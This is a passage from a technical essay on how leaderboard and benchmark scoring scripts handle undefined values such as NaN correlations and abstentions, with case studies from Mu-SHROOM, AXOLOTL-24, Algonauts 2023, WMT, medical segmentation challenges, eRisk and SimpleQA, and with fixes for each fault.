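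$$\bar\rho_{\text{constant}} = \frac{m \times 1 + (N - m) \times 0}{N} = \frac{m}{N}$$

The published results match. The two baselines have the same ρ in all 14 languages, and that ρ is always a whole number of answers divided by the size of the test set. The table shows six of the languages, and its places count the baselines as entries. The two baselines share each "Place by ρ", which comes from an alternative ranking the organisers published.

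| Language | ρ of both baselines | Mark all: IoU and place | Mark none: IoU and place | Place by ρ | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.100 (10 of 100) | 0.26, 22nd | 0.13, 24th | 23rd | 26 |
| Catalan | 0.060 (6 of 100) | 0.24, 20th | 0.08, 23rd | 22nd | 24 |
| Swedish | 0.014 (2 of 147) | 0.54, 13th | 0.02, 29th | 25th | 30 |
| Spanish | 0.013 (2 of 152) | 0.19, 26th | 0.09, 32nd | 30th | 35 |
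| English | 0 (0 of 154) | 0.35, 30th | 0.03, 43rd | 41st | 44 |
| Chinese | 0 (0 of 150) | 0.48, 7th | 0.02, 29th | 25th | 29 |

Farsi doesn't quite fit the derivation. Both baselines have a ρ of 0.01 there, or one answer in 100, but "mark none" has an IoU of exactly 0. If that answer had been free of hallucinations, "mark none" would have received an IoU of 1 on it. Most likely, the annotators had highlighted the whole answer evenly. Their marks were then constant, like the baselines' predictions, and the script apparently gave a ρ of 1 for that. If so, "mark none" received a ρ of 1 for predicting no hallucinations in a completely false answer. Strictly, then, the baselines' ρ is the share of answers on which the annotations don't vary.

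This had little effect on the official results, because the organisers ranked systems by IoU and used ρ only to break ties. They had also picked answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, so few answers had none, and the baselines got a ρ of at most 0.10 from them. Even that was enough in Czech to beat a third baseline, a language model trained for the task, which had a ρ of 0.05.

Unlike ρ, IoU also gives "mark all" and "mark none" different scores. On an answer with hallucinations, "mark all" scores the share of characters that most annotators marked, and "mark none" scores 0. "Mark all" therefore scores high when hallucinations take up much of the answer. In Chinese they took up almost half of the average answer, and "mark all" finished above 19 of the 26 teams and tied with another.

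One of the ties that ρ broke involved a system that apparently predicted no positives. In English, the team HausaNLP had the same IoU as "mark none", 0.0325. When the organisers resampled the test answers 100,000 times to see how stable the ranking was, HausaNLP never beat "mark none" on IoU, which suggests that it had marked nothing. Yet its ρ was 0.42, so its probabilities contained information about which characters were false. They were probably all just below the threshold for marking a character. A correlation computed only over predicted positives would have been undefined for this system, and under most fallbacks the system would have been indistinguishable from one that had learned nothing.

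The opposite happened to ATLANTIS, whose winning submission in Spanish had an IoU of 0.53 but a ρ of 0.0132, the same ρ as the two constants. Its ρ also equalled theirs in German and English. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the team's models were good at yes-or-no decisions and poor at ranking characters. A simpler explanation is that these submissions gave every character the same probability, perhaps because the team had filled in that field with a placeholder. Other ATLANTIS submissions reached a ρ of 0.38 in Spanish and 0.53 in English, so the team had systems that could rank characters. Readers can't tell from a leaderboard score of 0.0132 whether a system ranked the characters badly or didn't rank them at all.

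### The AXOLOTL exchange

Organisers seldom explain a fallback value in public, but those of AXOLOTL-24, a shared task on how words change meaning, did so when a participant challenged theirs. Systems had to decide whether each recent use of a word had one of the word's old senses or a new one. Some words had no recent uses with an old sense. For these words, the script gave an F1 of 1 to a system that predicted no old senses and 0 to one that predicted any.

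In *F-Score penalizes new senses too heavily*, a post to the task's mailing list on 27 March 2024, Kokosinskii (2024) argued that a zero for a single mistake was too harsh and suggested leaving such words out of the score. Kokosinskii also objected to how the script scored mistakes on ordinary words. If a word has 60 uses, half with sense *a* and half with sense *b*, a system that mistakes one use for the other old sense gets a macro F1 of 0.98. If it wrongly predicts a new sense for that use instead, it gets 0.66, because "new" counts as a third class with an F1 of 0 and lowers the average. A cautious team would therefore avoid predicting new senses, even though they were the point of the task.

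Andrey Kutuzov replied for the organisers the same day. They kept both rules, mainly because changing them so late in the contest would be unfair to the other teams. Kutuzov conceded that the 0 was arbitrary but argued that any other value would be "equally arbitrary", and that a 0 at least marks a degenerate case whose score isn't comparable with the others. The organisers didn't want to skip these words either, because they wanted to penalise systems that predict an old sense for such a word and so miss a complete change in meaning. They had intended the heavier penalty for wrongly predicting a new sense, since without it the task would become ordinary sense labelling. Kutuzov invited Kokosinskii to add the alternatives to the script as options, off by default, and thought future contests might adopt them.

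Fairness is a good reason not to change a rule halfway through, since teams may have tuned their systems to it, but it has no bearing on whether the rule was right. The argument against skipping words without old senses is stronger. If the script ignored them, systems would lose nothing by getting them wrong.

Kutuzov conceded more than necessary about the 0, though. If "has an old sense" is the positive class, a system that predicts one old sense has one false positive and no true positives, so the ordinary F1 formula gives 0 without any fallback. Only the 1 replaces an undefined 0/0. Kokosinskii's complaint about harshness is still valid, because a system that gets 39 of 40 uses right receives the same 0 as one that gets all 40 wrong. The task also used the adjusted Rand index, which compares how the system and the annotators group the uses, and Kutuzov thought it partly addressed the problem.

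### When a fallback of 1 is right

A system that predicts no positives when there are none has done the task perfectly. A message filter that flags nothing in a harmless conversation deserves full credit, and a fallback score of 0 would penalize a correct result. This argument supports the score of 1 in AXOLOTL-24 and the IoU rule in Mu-SHROOM.

The trouble is that an undefined correlation doesn't only occur in this situation. Consider a contest that computes a correlation over predicted positives for each conversation separately:

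| | System marks nothing | System marks only harmless messages | System marks some abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation has no abuse | Undefined, and correct | Undefined, all false alarms | – |
| Conversation has abuse | Undefined, all abuse missed | Undefined, all abuse missed and false alarms | Usually defined |

The correlation is undefined for a system that marks only harmless messages, because the gold grades of those messages are all 0. A script that computes ρ and replaces any NaN with 1 gives full marks for all four undefined cases, though only one is correct. In the ten-message example, a system that marked the four harmless messages and none of the six abusive ones would tie with B for first place. To reward only the correct case, the script has to check the gold labels as well as the predictions before it returns 1. The correct case can't occur when a contest computes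 a single correlation over a test set known to contain positives, so C, which wrongly marked nothing, should not get a 1.

Even a script that checks the gold labels can be exploited if most test items are clean. A system that flags nothing then gets full marks on most of them, much as always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right most of the time in Finley's case.

Mu-SHROOM's rule for ρ was looser still, because it accepted any constant, even a probability of 1 for every character of a clean answer, which the rule in *r2_score* would have rejected. Mu-SHROOM's rule was also too strict with good systems. A system that gives the characters of a clean answer probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 predicts almost no chance of an error, but it gets 0 because the two numbers differ.

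How much this matters depends on the share of clean answers, $p$. Suppose a system averages a correlation of $r$ on answers with hallucinations and never gives exactly the same probability to every character. Its overall score is $(1-p)\,r$, while a constant gets $p$. The constant wins when

$$p > \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The best French system had a ρ of 0.62 on a test set with no clean answers. It would score below "mark none" on a test set where more than about 38% of answers were clean. When Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen French answers instead of selected ones, they found factual errors in 57, so up to 43% were clean. If 43% of a test set were clean, "mark none" and "mark all" would both average 0.43. The best French system would average about 0.35 if it ranked characters as well as before, unless its team rounded small probabilities to zero.

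## How averages that skip undefined correlations can be gamed

A contest that averages many separate correlations, as Mu-SHROOM did, can drop every group of items whose correlation is undefined and average the rest. This looks neutral because the organiser doesn't have to choose a fallback value. It can also happen by accident, because pandas, a Python library for tables, leaves undefined values (NaN) out of averages by default.

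Dropping a group from the average is fair to all systems if its gold grades are all the same, because the correlation is then undefined for every system. But a system can also remove any group it does badly on from its own average by predicting the same value for every item in that group.

### An example with three languages

Suppose a contest has systems grade the severity of messages in three languages, computes a rank correlation in each, and averages the three. One system gets 0.80 in English, 0.60 in Spanish and 0.10 in Finnish. Its team then replaces the grades in the weaker languages with a constant:

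| Predictions | English | Spanish | Finnish | Average, undefined dropped | Average, undefined counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grades in all three | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant in Finnish | 0.80 | 0.60 | – | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Constant in Spanish and Finnish | 0.80 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.27 |

If the script drops undefined groups, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 as the system stops grading two of the three languages. With $n$ groups and an average of $\bar r$, deleting group $j$ changes the average by

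$$\frac{\bar r - r_j}{n - 1}$$

Deleting any group with a below-average correlation therefore raises the score. The highest score a team can reach this way is the correlation in its best group. To choose which groups to delete, the team needs only a rough estimate of how well its system does on each, which it can get from the development data.

Scoring an undefined correlation as 0 instead of skipping it removes the gain from making it undefined, except in groups where the correlation would otherwise be negative. Checking for missing predictions doesn't catch this, because the file still contains a grade for every message.

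### The Algonauts 2023 contest

A participant in a neuroscience contest ran into this fault by mistake in June 2023. Teams in the contest, described in *The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge* (Gifford, Lahner and colleagues, 2023), had to predict how eight people's brains responded to photographs of natural scenes. Functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow, recorded the responses at many small locations in the visual part of the brain. For each person, teams received the responses to between 8,779 and 9,841 images and had to predict the responses to between 159 and 395 more.

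The score treats each location as a group and the test images as its items. At location $v$, the script computes Pearson's correlation $R_v$ between the predicted and measured responses, squares it, and divides by the noise ceiling $NC_v$, the share of the variation that a perfect model could predict despite the noise in the scans. The contest score is the median over all locations in all eight people:

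$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{median}\left(\frac{R_1^2}{NC_1}, \ldots, \frac{R_V^2}{NC_V}\right)$$

The organisers' baseline, built on the image-recognition network AlexNet, scored 40.48. The published formula doesn't cover locations where the predictions are constant, which makes $R_v$ 0/0. Constant predictions are plausible because the organisers had standardised the responses to average about zero, so a model with no information about a location would sensibly predict zero for every image.

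On 12 June, a participant, ChanceLevel (2023), posted *Optimizing the score by choosing which voxels will be taken into account* on the contest's forum. ChanceLevel had submitted one model's predictions twice, but a mistake had left up to a quarter of the locations in the second file at zero. Yet the damaged file scored higher than the complete one, 57.32 against 54.20. ChanceLevel suspected that the script removed undefined correlations before computing the score, and warned that the contest could become a "pattern of zeros optimisation".

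Removing a random quarter of the locations would hardly have moved the median, so the ones left at zero must have been worse than average. The gain of 3.1 points was larger than another participant's gain from deliberate overfitting. Two weeks earlier, huze (2023), in *Issue*, had pointed out that each submission received 495 separate test scores for brain regions. A team could use these scores to pick its best submission for each region and combine those predictions into one file. When huze did this with eight submissions, the best of which had scored 57.46, the combined file scored 58.27. The organisers kept the regional scores because they thought the feedback helped participants. They expected this kind of overfitting to produce gains of 1% at most, and relied on submission limits to discourage it.

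ChanceLevel knew from the regional scores that an earlier submission had scored 100% on a small region in the left hemisphere of the sixth person. On 18 June, ChanceLevel reported having kept the predictions for four locations in that region, set everything else to zero, and scored 100%. For comparison, the model that eventually came second in the contest scored 63.52, according to its developer's group, the Kriegeskorte Lab (2023). Limits on submissions couldn't have prevented this, since one submission was enough once ChanceLevel knew which locations to keep.

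A weak correlation can score 100% at a location where the scans are noisy, because the formula divides by the noise ceiling. If the noise ceiling is 0.04, a correlation of 0.2 is enough. With so many locations, some are likely to reach 100% partly by luck, and a script that drops undefined values lets a team keep only those.

The organisers didn't post the scoring code in the thread, and the code quoted there is huze's guess at it ("if this is the code"). That code computes the squared correlations, divides them by the noise ceilings, and takes the median with a NumPy function that ignores NaN values. The guess fits everything ChanceLevel observed. huze proposed replacing each NaN with 0 before taking an ordinary median.

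### Why replacing the undefined values was not enough

Zero works better as a fallback here than it did for the earlier rank correlations, because the Algonauts score squares each correlation. No location can score below 0, so a constant prediction cannot beat a real one. With huze's fix, ChanceLevel's file with four live locations would have scored 0.

Using the median would still have let teams ignore almost half of the brain, because lowering a location's score to 0 does not change the median if that score is already below it. In the three-language example, a constant prediction in Finnish lowers the mean from 0.50 to 0.47 when undefined values count as 0, but the median stays at 0.60.

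The next table shows the effect on a larger scale. It assumes that a model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 across all locations, and that a team replaces the predictions with a constant at the worst-scoring locations first.

| Locations abandoned | Median, undefined dropped | Median, undefined counted as 0 | Mean, undefined counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Worst 25% | 62.5 | 50 | 46.9 |
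| Worst 49% | 74.5 | 50 | 38.0 |
| Worst 75% | 87.5 | 0 | 21.9 |

Replacing the undefined values removes the reward for abandoning locations, but under a median, a team is still not penalized until it has abandoned half of them. A team could therefore work only on the half of the brain that is easiest to predict, which would be a poor result for a contest meant to produce models of the whole visual system. Under a mean, abandoning any location lowers the overall score unless that location's score was already 0.

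Dividing by a very small noise ceiling can produce an enormous score at one location, which could distort the mean but would barely affect the median. An organiser who uses the mean therefore needs to cap such scores or leave out the noisiest locations. Choosing those locations from the measured data alone keeps the selection the same for every team.

On 20 June an organiser told ChanceLevel that they had dealt with the undefined correlations and replaced the median with a mean. The previous edition of the contest had already used an average over all locations, according to its page on CodaLab (2021).

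Switching to a mean also changed the scores of honest submissions. ChanceLevel's best model made predictions everywhere, so the treatment of undefined values shouldn't have affected it, but its regional scores shifted by several points in both directions. In the eighth person's right hemisphere, the score for early visual areas rose from 57.6 to 61.1, while the ventral score fell from 63.9 to 60.6. ChanceLevel called these changes chaotic and asked to see the code, and the organisers attributed them to the switch to a mean.

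That explanation may be incomplete. The small region that had scored 100 now scored 67.7. If it contained only the four locations ChanceLevel had used, its mean should have been at least 75, the lowest possible mean for four scores with a median of 100 and none below zero. Perhaps the organisers also changed how they capped scores above the noise ceiling, or the region had more than four locations.

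The organisers also applied the new rule to old submissions. ChanceLevel had asked for this because other teams could have benefited from the fault without knowing it. On 21 June, cvailab (2023) asked in *the number of submissions* why their submission count had doubled, and an organiser explained that they were re-running every participant's submissions on the updated code. The contest's official phase lasted until late July (The Algonauts Project, 2023), so teams had about five weeks left to work with the corrected score.

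Some undefined values remained. In *Unexpectedly low score for Colab test predictions*, posted on 20 June, alex12341 (2023) quoted warnings from the scoring log about the mean of an empty list, and an organiser replied that they were nothing to worry about. The warnings probably came from regions that some of the eight people lacked. Missing regions would affect the regional feedback but not the ranking, which Gifford and colleagues had defined over individual locations.

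### Grouped correlations in machine translation

The same fault existed in a long-running annual contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, that ranks programs for grading translations. These programs are usually called metrics, but in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) call them auto-raters, which distinguishes them from the score used to rank them. An auto-rater does well if its grades agree with those of human raters.

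The organisers collect translations of the same source sentences from several translation systems. They can then compare the auto-rater with the human raters in different ways. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) follows Deutsch and colleagues in distinguishing three:

- Grouping by item puts all translations of one source sentence in a group, computes a correlation in each group, and averages.
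- Grouping by system does the same with all translations from one system.
- No grouping pools everything into a single correlation.

Pooling would leave no groups to drop, but an auto-rater could then get a good correlation by recognising which sentences are hard to translate, even if it couldn't tell a good translation of a sentence from a bad one. Grouping by item removes this advantage because it compares only translations of the same sentence. It also creates many small groups, each with one translation per system, and the grades in such a small group can easily all be equal.

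The human scores can be equal because the translations are good. In MQM, a rating scheme that WMT has used for years, raters mark the errors in each translation and generally deduct one point for a minor error and five for a major one. If every system translates an easy sentence without a mistake, all the translations get 0. The automatic scores can be equal if the auto-rater gives only a few distinct grades.

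The version of Kendall's τ that corrects for ties, called $\tau_b$, is undefined in both cases. Let $C$ be the number of pairs of translations that the auto-rater and the human raters put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Let $T_h$ be the number of pairs tied only in the human grades and $T_m$ the number tied only in the automatic ones. Then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

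If the auto-rater gives every translation in the group the same grade, it orders no pairs, so $C$, $D$ and $T_h$ are all zero and the formula gives 0/0. If the human grades are all equal, $C$, $D$ and $T_m$ are zero and the formula again gives 0/0. The scoring at WMT 2022 left such groups out and averaged the others. An auto-rater therefore got no credit for correctly giving full marks to ten perfect translations, and no penalty for giving equal marks to ten very different ones.

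### Raising the score by rounding

Deutsch and colleagues showed how an auto-rater could exploit this. They divided the range of grades from Metric-X, a neural auto-rater, into buckets of equal width, so that grades in the same bucket became ties. This only removes information, yet the average τ rose by a large margin, and the number of groups with a defined correlation fell.

For example, suppose an auto-rater grades three translations of each of three sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. The human raters rank one translation of each sentence worst, one in the middle and one best. The buckets are numbered from 1 to 4, and each is a quarter of a point wide.

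| Source sentence | Grades for worst, middle, best | $\tau_b$ | Buckets | $\tau_b$ after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20, 0.55, 0.90 | 1.00 | 1, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.35, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.33 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.66, 0.62, 0.60 | −1.00 | 3, 3, 3 | undefined |
| Average of defined values | | 0.11 | | 0.91 |

Rounding drops the third sentence from the average, where the auto-rater had the order exactly backwards. It also raises the score on the second sentence by turning a wrong order into a tie, which $\tau_b$ penalises less. If the script counted the third sentence as 0, the average after rounding would be 0.61, still well above 0.11. So dropped groups probably don't account for the whole rise that Deutsch and colleagues measured.

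Rounding the auto-rater's grades in this example requires only a choice of bucket width and no knowledge of the human grades, whereas ChanceLevel needed regional test scores to find the right locations. The auto-rater is usually most likely to misorder a group of translations when it gives them nearly the same grade. Rounding turns these near-ties into exact ties, which tends to remove those groups from the average.

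Deutsch and colleagues analyzed WMT 2022 data after the contest and did not accuse any team of rounding its grades to gain an advantage. Most of the strong auto-raters then were neural networks trained to output decimals, which rarely give two different translations the same grade. The fault matters more for auto-raters that prompt a language model for a grade, because language models tend to output round numbers.

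Even when nobody intends to exploit the rule, two auto-raters can be scored on different sets of sentences. An auto-rater that never gives ties is scored on every sentence where the human raters saw a difference, but frequent ties limit the score to sentences where the auto-rater detected a clear difference.

### What later contests did

In 2023, WMT replaced segment-level τ with a tie-aware pairwise accuracy that Deutsch and colleagues proposed, and it used the new metric again in 2024 and 2025. This accuracy is the share of translation pairs on which the auto-rater agrees with the human raters, counting a tie as correct if the human raters also tied the pair. It is defined for every group with at least two translations, so a constant prediction no longer removes a group from the average.

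The 2025 results include a direct test of this. Lavie and colleagues entered a trivial baseline called sentinel-src, which grades a translation using only the source sentence, so it should give all translations of a sentence the same grade. Under the 2022 rule, its correlation would have been undefined in every group, and it would have had no score. Under the new rule, it averaged 0.193 over 14 language pairs, because it was correct only on pairs that the human raters had also tied. The best auto-rater got 0.558. Only one entry in that comparison, the language model Llama 4 Maverick, scored lower than sentinel-src, with 0.176.

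Scores can also be missing for whole language pairs when a team doesn't enter all of them. In 2025, three auto-raters returned grades for only three language pairs. Their averages would have covered different data from the other auto-raters' averages, so Lavie and colleagues left these auto-raters out of the summary tables and reported their results only by language pair.

The rules for the score-prediction task at WMT (2026) require a team to grade every translation of every segment in any language pair it enters. This prevents teams from skipping hard segments but not from predicting a constant, so whether they can gain by doing that depends on the scoring formula. According to the task description, teams would be ranked by correlation with human grades, with the formula to be chosen later.

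WMT (2026) also introduced a task in which systems decide whether a translation is free of errors. The task is scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation applied to yes-or-no answers. The coefficient is undefined (0/0) for a system that gives every translation the same label. If the organisers compute it for each language pair and average the results, they will need a fallback value for undefined scores.

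At least one contest still uses the older statistic. In 2026, IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, held at a conference on spoken-language translation, ranked auto-raters partly by $\tau_b$ grouped by item. Whether rounding would remove difficult groups from the track's average depends on how its scoring script handles undefined values.

### How people discovered the two faults

The Algonauts case is the stronger evidence that a team can exploit dropped groups in practice. ChanceLevel's scores came from a live contest, and the files behind the first two differed only in the locations left at zero, so there is little doubt about the cause. The WMT experiment shows that the same exploit works on translation data, but nobody has shown that it changed the 2022 team rankings.

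Participants were also more likely to notice the fault at Algonauts than at WMT. Algonauts teams saw their test scores soon after each submission, which is how ChanceLevel discovered that a damaged file had scored higher than a complete one. The organisers had a corrected script eight days after the first post. At WMT, the human grades often arrive after teams have submitted. In 2026 the leaderboard showed only how well each auto-rater agreed with automatically generated stand-ins for the human grades, and the organisers expected the real grades around September, a month after the deadline. This delay leaves a team whose score benefits from ties with no second result to compare it with, and researchers found the problem only when they re-analysed the data.

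An exploit is also harder to recognise in an auto-rater's output, because whole-number grades are common there, while thousands of zeros in a file of brain responses look suspicious. One of the 2025 entries had a language model grade seven aspects of a translation from 0 to 10 before it gave an overall grade from 0 to 100. A system of this type can produce many ties even if its developers don't intend to exploit the metric, and under the 2022 rule they might have mistaken the effect of dropped groups for better grading.

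Reporting coverage next to each score would have exposed both faults without inspecting the predictions. ChanceLevel's 100% was based on four locations, and Metric-X's τ was based on fewer sentences as it rose with wider buckets.

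## Abstention and missing answers in other leaderboard scores

A score doesn't have to be a correlation to have this fault. The fault appears whenever an organiser averages credit over the items that a system chose to answer. With $A$ for the set of answered items and $c_i$ for the credit on item $i$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} c_i$$

Answering another item raises this average only if that item earns more than the current average. A system therefore scores highest by answering only the item it is surest of, and a system that answers nothing gets 0/0, which is undefined. Precision is the most familiar example. In that case, $A$ is the set of predicted positives, and each one earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

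Organisers can take back control of the denominator by dividing by the number of all items, $N$, and giving every unanswered item a fixed credit $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i \in A} c_i + a\,(N - |A|)\Big)$$

A system now gains by answering an item whenever its expected credit for the answer is above $a$. It can no longer shrink its test set, but a badly chosen $a$ creates a new degenerate strategy. If $a$ is too high, a system scores best by abstaining. If a wrong answer scores at least as high as abstaining, a system scores best by guessing.

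### Hard cases left out of medical imaging contests

Many contests in medical imaging are about segmentation, in which a system marks the pixels of a scan that belong to an organ or a tumour. The usual score is the Dice coefficient. If the system marks the set of pixels $S$ and the annotators marked the set $G$,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}$$

The Dice score is F1 computed over pixels. Organisers usually average it over the test scans and rank systems by their averages. If the script averages only the results it has, a team can raise its average by withholding its worst ones, just as a system could by making its weakest correlations undefined.

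Reinke, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *How to Exploit Weaknesses in Biomedical Challenge Design and Organization*, estimated how often leaving out poor results would have changed the winner. They collected every algorithm's score on every scan in 50 segmentation tasks from MICCAI 2015, a conference on medical image computing. For each algorithm, they deleted all results with a Dice score below 0.5, averaged the rest and recalculated its rank. Of the 396 losing algorithms, 25% would have come first. In 8% of the tasks, every participant could have won this way.

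Deleting every result below 0.5 removed a median of a quarter of the scans, which an organiser might well notice. But 11% of the losing algorithms would have won by leaving out only the 5% of scans they did worst on. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 549 tasks from 150 contests and found a median of 20 test cases per task, so 5% of a typical test set is a single scan.

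Reinke and colleagues used the gold labels to find the bad results in their simulation, an advantage real teams wouldn't have had. They argue that a person could have spotted such failures by eye. That seems right for a liver outline that misses half the liver, but less certain for a tiny lesion, where a few pixels can determine the score. The simulation also appears to have removed results from one algorithm at a time while leaving its rivals' results complete. If every team withheld its bad results, much of the advantage would cancel out. Close rankings also made the trick easier. When Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled the test scans, first place was stable in only 21% of the 2015 tasks ranked by Dice.

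Missing results were already common in 2015. Of the 445 algorithms in the analysis, 17% lacked a result for at least one scan, and one lacked 73% of its results. Reinke and colleagues don't accuse anyone of omitting results on purpose, but they expect someone to exploit every such loophole eventually. For 82% of the tasks in Maier-Hein and colleagues' survey, the organisers gave no information about how they handled missing results.

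For Dice, Reinke and colleagues recommend counting a missing result as 0, which is the second formula with $a$ = 0. No result can score below 0, so withholding one never helps. Organisers also often use the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the marked outline is from the true one at its worst point. A distance has no obvious worst value to assign to a missing result. For such scores, organisers can rank the algorithms on each scan separately and put any algorithm without a result last for that scan.

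### Images with nothing to find

If a scan contains no tumour and the system marks nothing, $S$ and $G$ are both empty and Dice is 0/0, so the organiser needs a fallback value. If the system marks even one pixel of such a scan, its Dice is 0.

In a constructed example, 70 of 100 scans are clean and 30 show a tumour. Two systems outline the tumours equally well, with an average Dice of 0.80, but one also marks a few stray pixels on 30 of the clean scans. A third submission marks no pixels on any scan.

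| Submission | Both empty counts as 1 | Both empty counts as 0 | Both empty skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| False alarms on 30 clean scans | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Nothing marked on any scan | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a fallback of 1, the empty submission beats a system that outlined all 30 tumours. With a fallback of 0, the empty submission scores 0, but the metric can't distinguish the two real systems, because a correct blank scores the same as a false alarm.

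Skipping the undefined scans gives the most sensible order of the three, even though skipping caused trouble with correlations. A system can make a correlation undefined on any group by predicting a constant, but it can make Dice undefined only by correctly leaving a clean scan blank. If it leaves a tumour unmarked, its Dice is 0 and stays in the average.

The fallback of 1 also affects teams that have no intention of submitting blanks. Suppose a system thinks that a scan shows a tumour with probability $\pi$, and that its outline would get a Dice of $d$ if there is one. Marking the scan earns $\pi d$ on average, and leaving it blank earns $1 - \pi$. Leaving it blank is better when

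$$\pi < \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

With $d$ = 0.8 the threshold is 0.56, and with $d$ = 0.5 it is 0.67. A team that tunes its system to this score will leave some scans blank even when a tumour is more likely than not, although the system is meant to find tumours. The worse the system is at drawing outlines, the more often this will happen.

Maier-Hein and colleagues found that 92% of 383 segmentation tasks used Dice, but the problem arises only where some images are empty. A contest on outlining the liver in abdominal scans has almost no empty images, whereas a contest based on screening data could have mostly empty ones.

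Mu-SHROOM, the hallucination contest, also used a fallback of 1 for its overlap score. Its "mark none" baseline scored 0.0325 in English, which is 5/154 for the 154 answers, presumably because five of them had no character that more than half of the annotators marked.

### Delay measured only on correct alerts

In eRisk, an annual series of contests, systems read people's posts on the discussion site Reddit in the order they appeared. The aim is to raise an alert as early as possible about anyone who shows signs of a condition such as depression. After each round, a system either raises an alert, which is final, or waits for more. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, describe how the organisers score delay. If a system raises a correct alert about person $u$ after reading $k_u$ pieces of writing, the penalty is

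$$\text{penalty}(k_u) = -1 + \frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.0078\,(k_u - 1)}}$$

and speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the system's true positives. An alert after the first piece has no penalty. A median of 8 pieces gives a speed of 0.97, and a median of 69 gives 0.74.

The median excludes people the system missed. Sadeque and colleagues, who devised the measure, had computed delay over everyone with the condition. The eRisk organisers narrowed it to the true positives because a missed person never triggers an alert and so has no delay to measure. This is reasonable, but it means that the system's own alerts determine whose delays count, and a system can get a perfect speed with a single correct alert if that alert is quick.

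A run in the 2025 contest did exactly that. The test set had 102 people with depression and 807 without:

| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 | Speed | F1 × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTECMAR-UTB, run 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| COTECMAR-UTB, run 0 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Capy-team, run 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Lotu-Ixa, run 3 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
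| HIT-SCIR, run 4 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

A recall of 0.01 means COTECMAR-UTB's run 1 found one of the 102 people, and its precision implies that it raised four alerts in total. It still has a higher speed than HIT-SCIR's run, which found about 96. Capy-team's figures match what a system would get by raising an alert about everybody almost immediately, which also gives a perfect speed.

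The organisers therefore multiply speed by F1. The product is close to zero whenever either factor is, so a system can't score well on speed alone, whether it raises one lucky alert or flags everyone. A plain average would have given COTECMAR-UTB's run 1 a score of 0.51 and Capy-team 0.60, which is higher than the 0.57 of COTECMAR-UTB's slower but more useful run 0. Speed still makes little difference to the results. All but one of the 50 runs had a speed of at least 0.91, so their combined scores were close to F1.

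Speed was equally uninformative in the 2022 contest on gambling addiction. Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2022*, report F1 scores from 0.075 to 0.808 for runs with a speed of 1.000. Three of those runs came from Mármol-Romero, Jiménez-Zafra and colleagues (2022), who report in *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2022* an F1 of 0.546 for their first version, 0.670 after they removed web addresses from the posts, and 0.808 when they instead trained the original version as a two-class classifier. All three usually raised their correct alerts at the first post, so speed couldn't reflect the improvement in F1.

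Three runs by another team, RELAI, had no correct alerts. The median of an empty list is undefined, and the organisers left the speed for these runs blank.

An older eRisk score, ERDE, has a fixed denominator but can still favour systems that raise no alerts. It is an average penalty over all people, so lower is better. The penalty is 1 for a missed case, a small amount for a false alarm, and between 0 and 1 for a correct alert, depending on its delay. In 2022, 81 of the 2,079 people were gamblers, so a system that never raised an alert would score 81/2,079, or 0.039. The three RELAI runs scored 0.039. Three runs by the team UNSL found between 91% and 95% of the gamblers but scored slightly worse on ERDE5, at 0.041. On ERDE5, the penalty for a correct alert rises steeply around the fifth post. UNSL's median alert came after 11 or 12 posts, when the penalty was almost as large as for a miss,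 and its false alarms added to its score. On ERDE50, which allows about fifty posts, UNSL scored 0.008 and RELAI still scored 0.039.

The 2026 contest kept both scores. In *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, Chiu (2026) describes tuning a small network, which decides when to alert, to minimise ERDE50. Teams build their systems around such formulas, so a setting that favours silence can affect how systems are designed as well as how they rank.

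### Questions that language models decline

Benchmarks for language models have the same choice of denominator when a model may answer "I don't know". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. A grading model sorts the responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of the benchmark's scores, "correct given attempted", is the share of attempted questions that were answered correctly. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 4,325 would score 100% on this measure.

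Wei and colleagues therefore also report the share of all questions that the model got right, and combine the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean. With $c$ correct answers, $|A|$ attempts and $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + |A|}$$

The model with a single correct answer then gets 0.05%. The table gives results for four models from that time. The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows the score in points per 100 questions if each wrong answer cancels a correct one.

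| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct given attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
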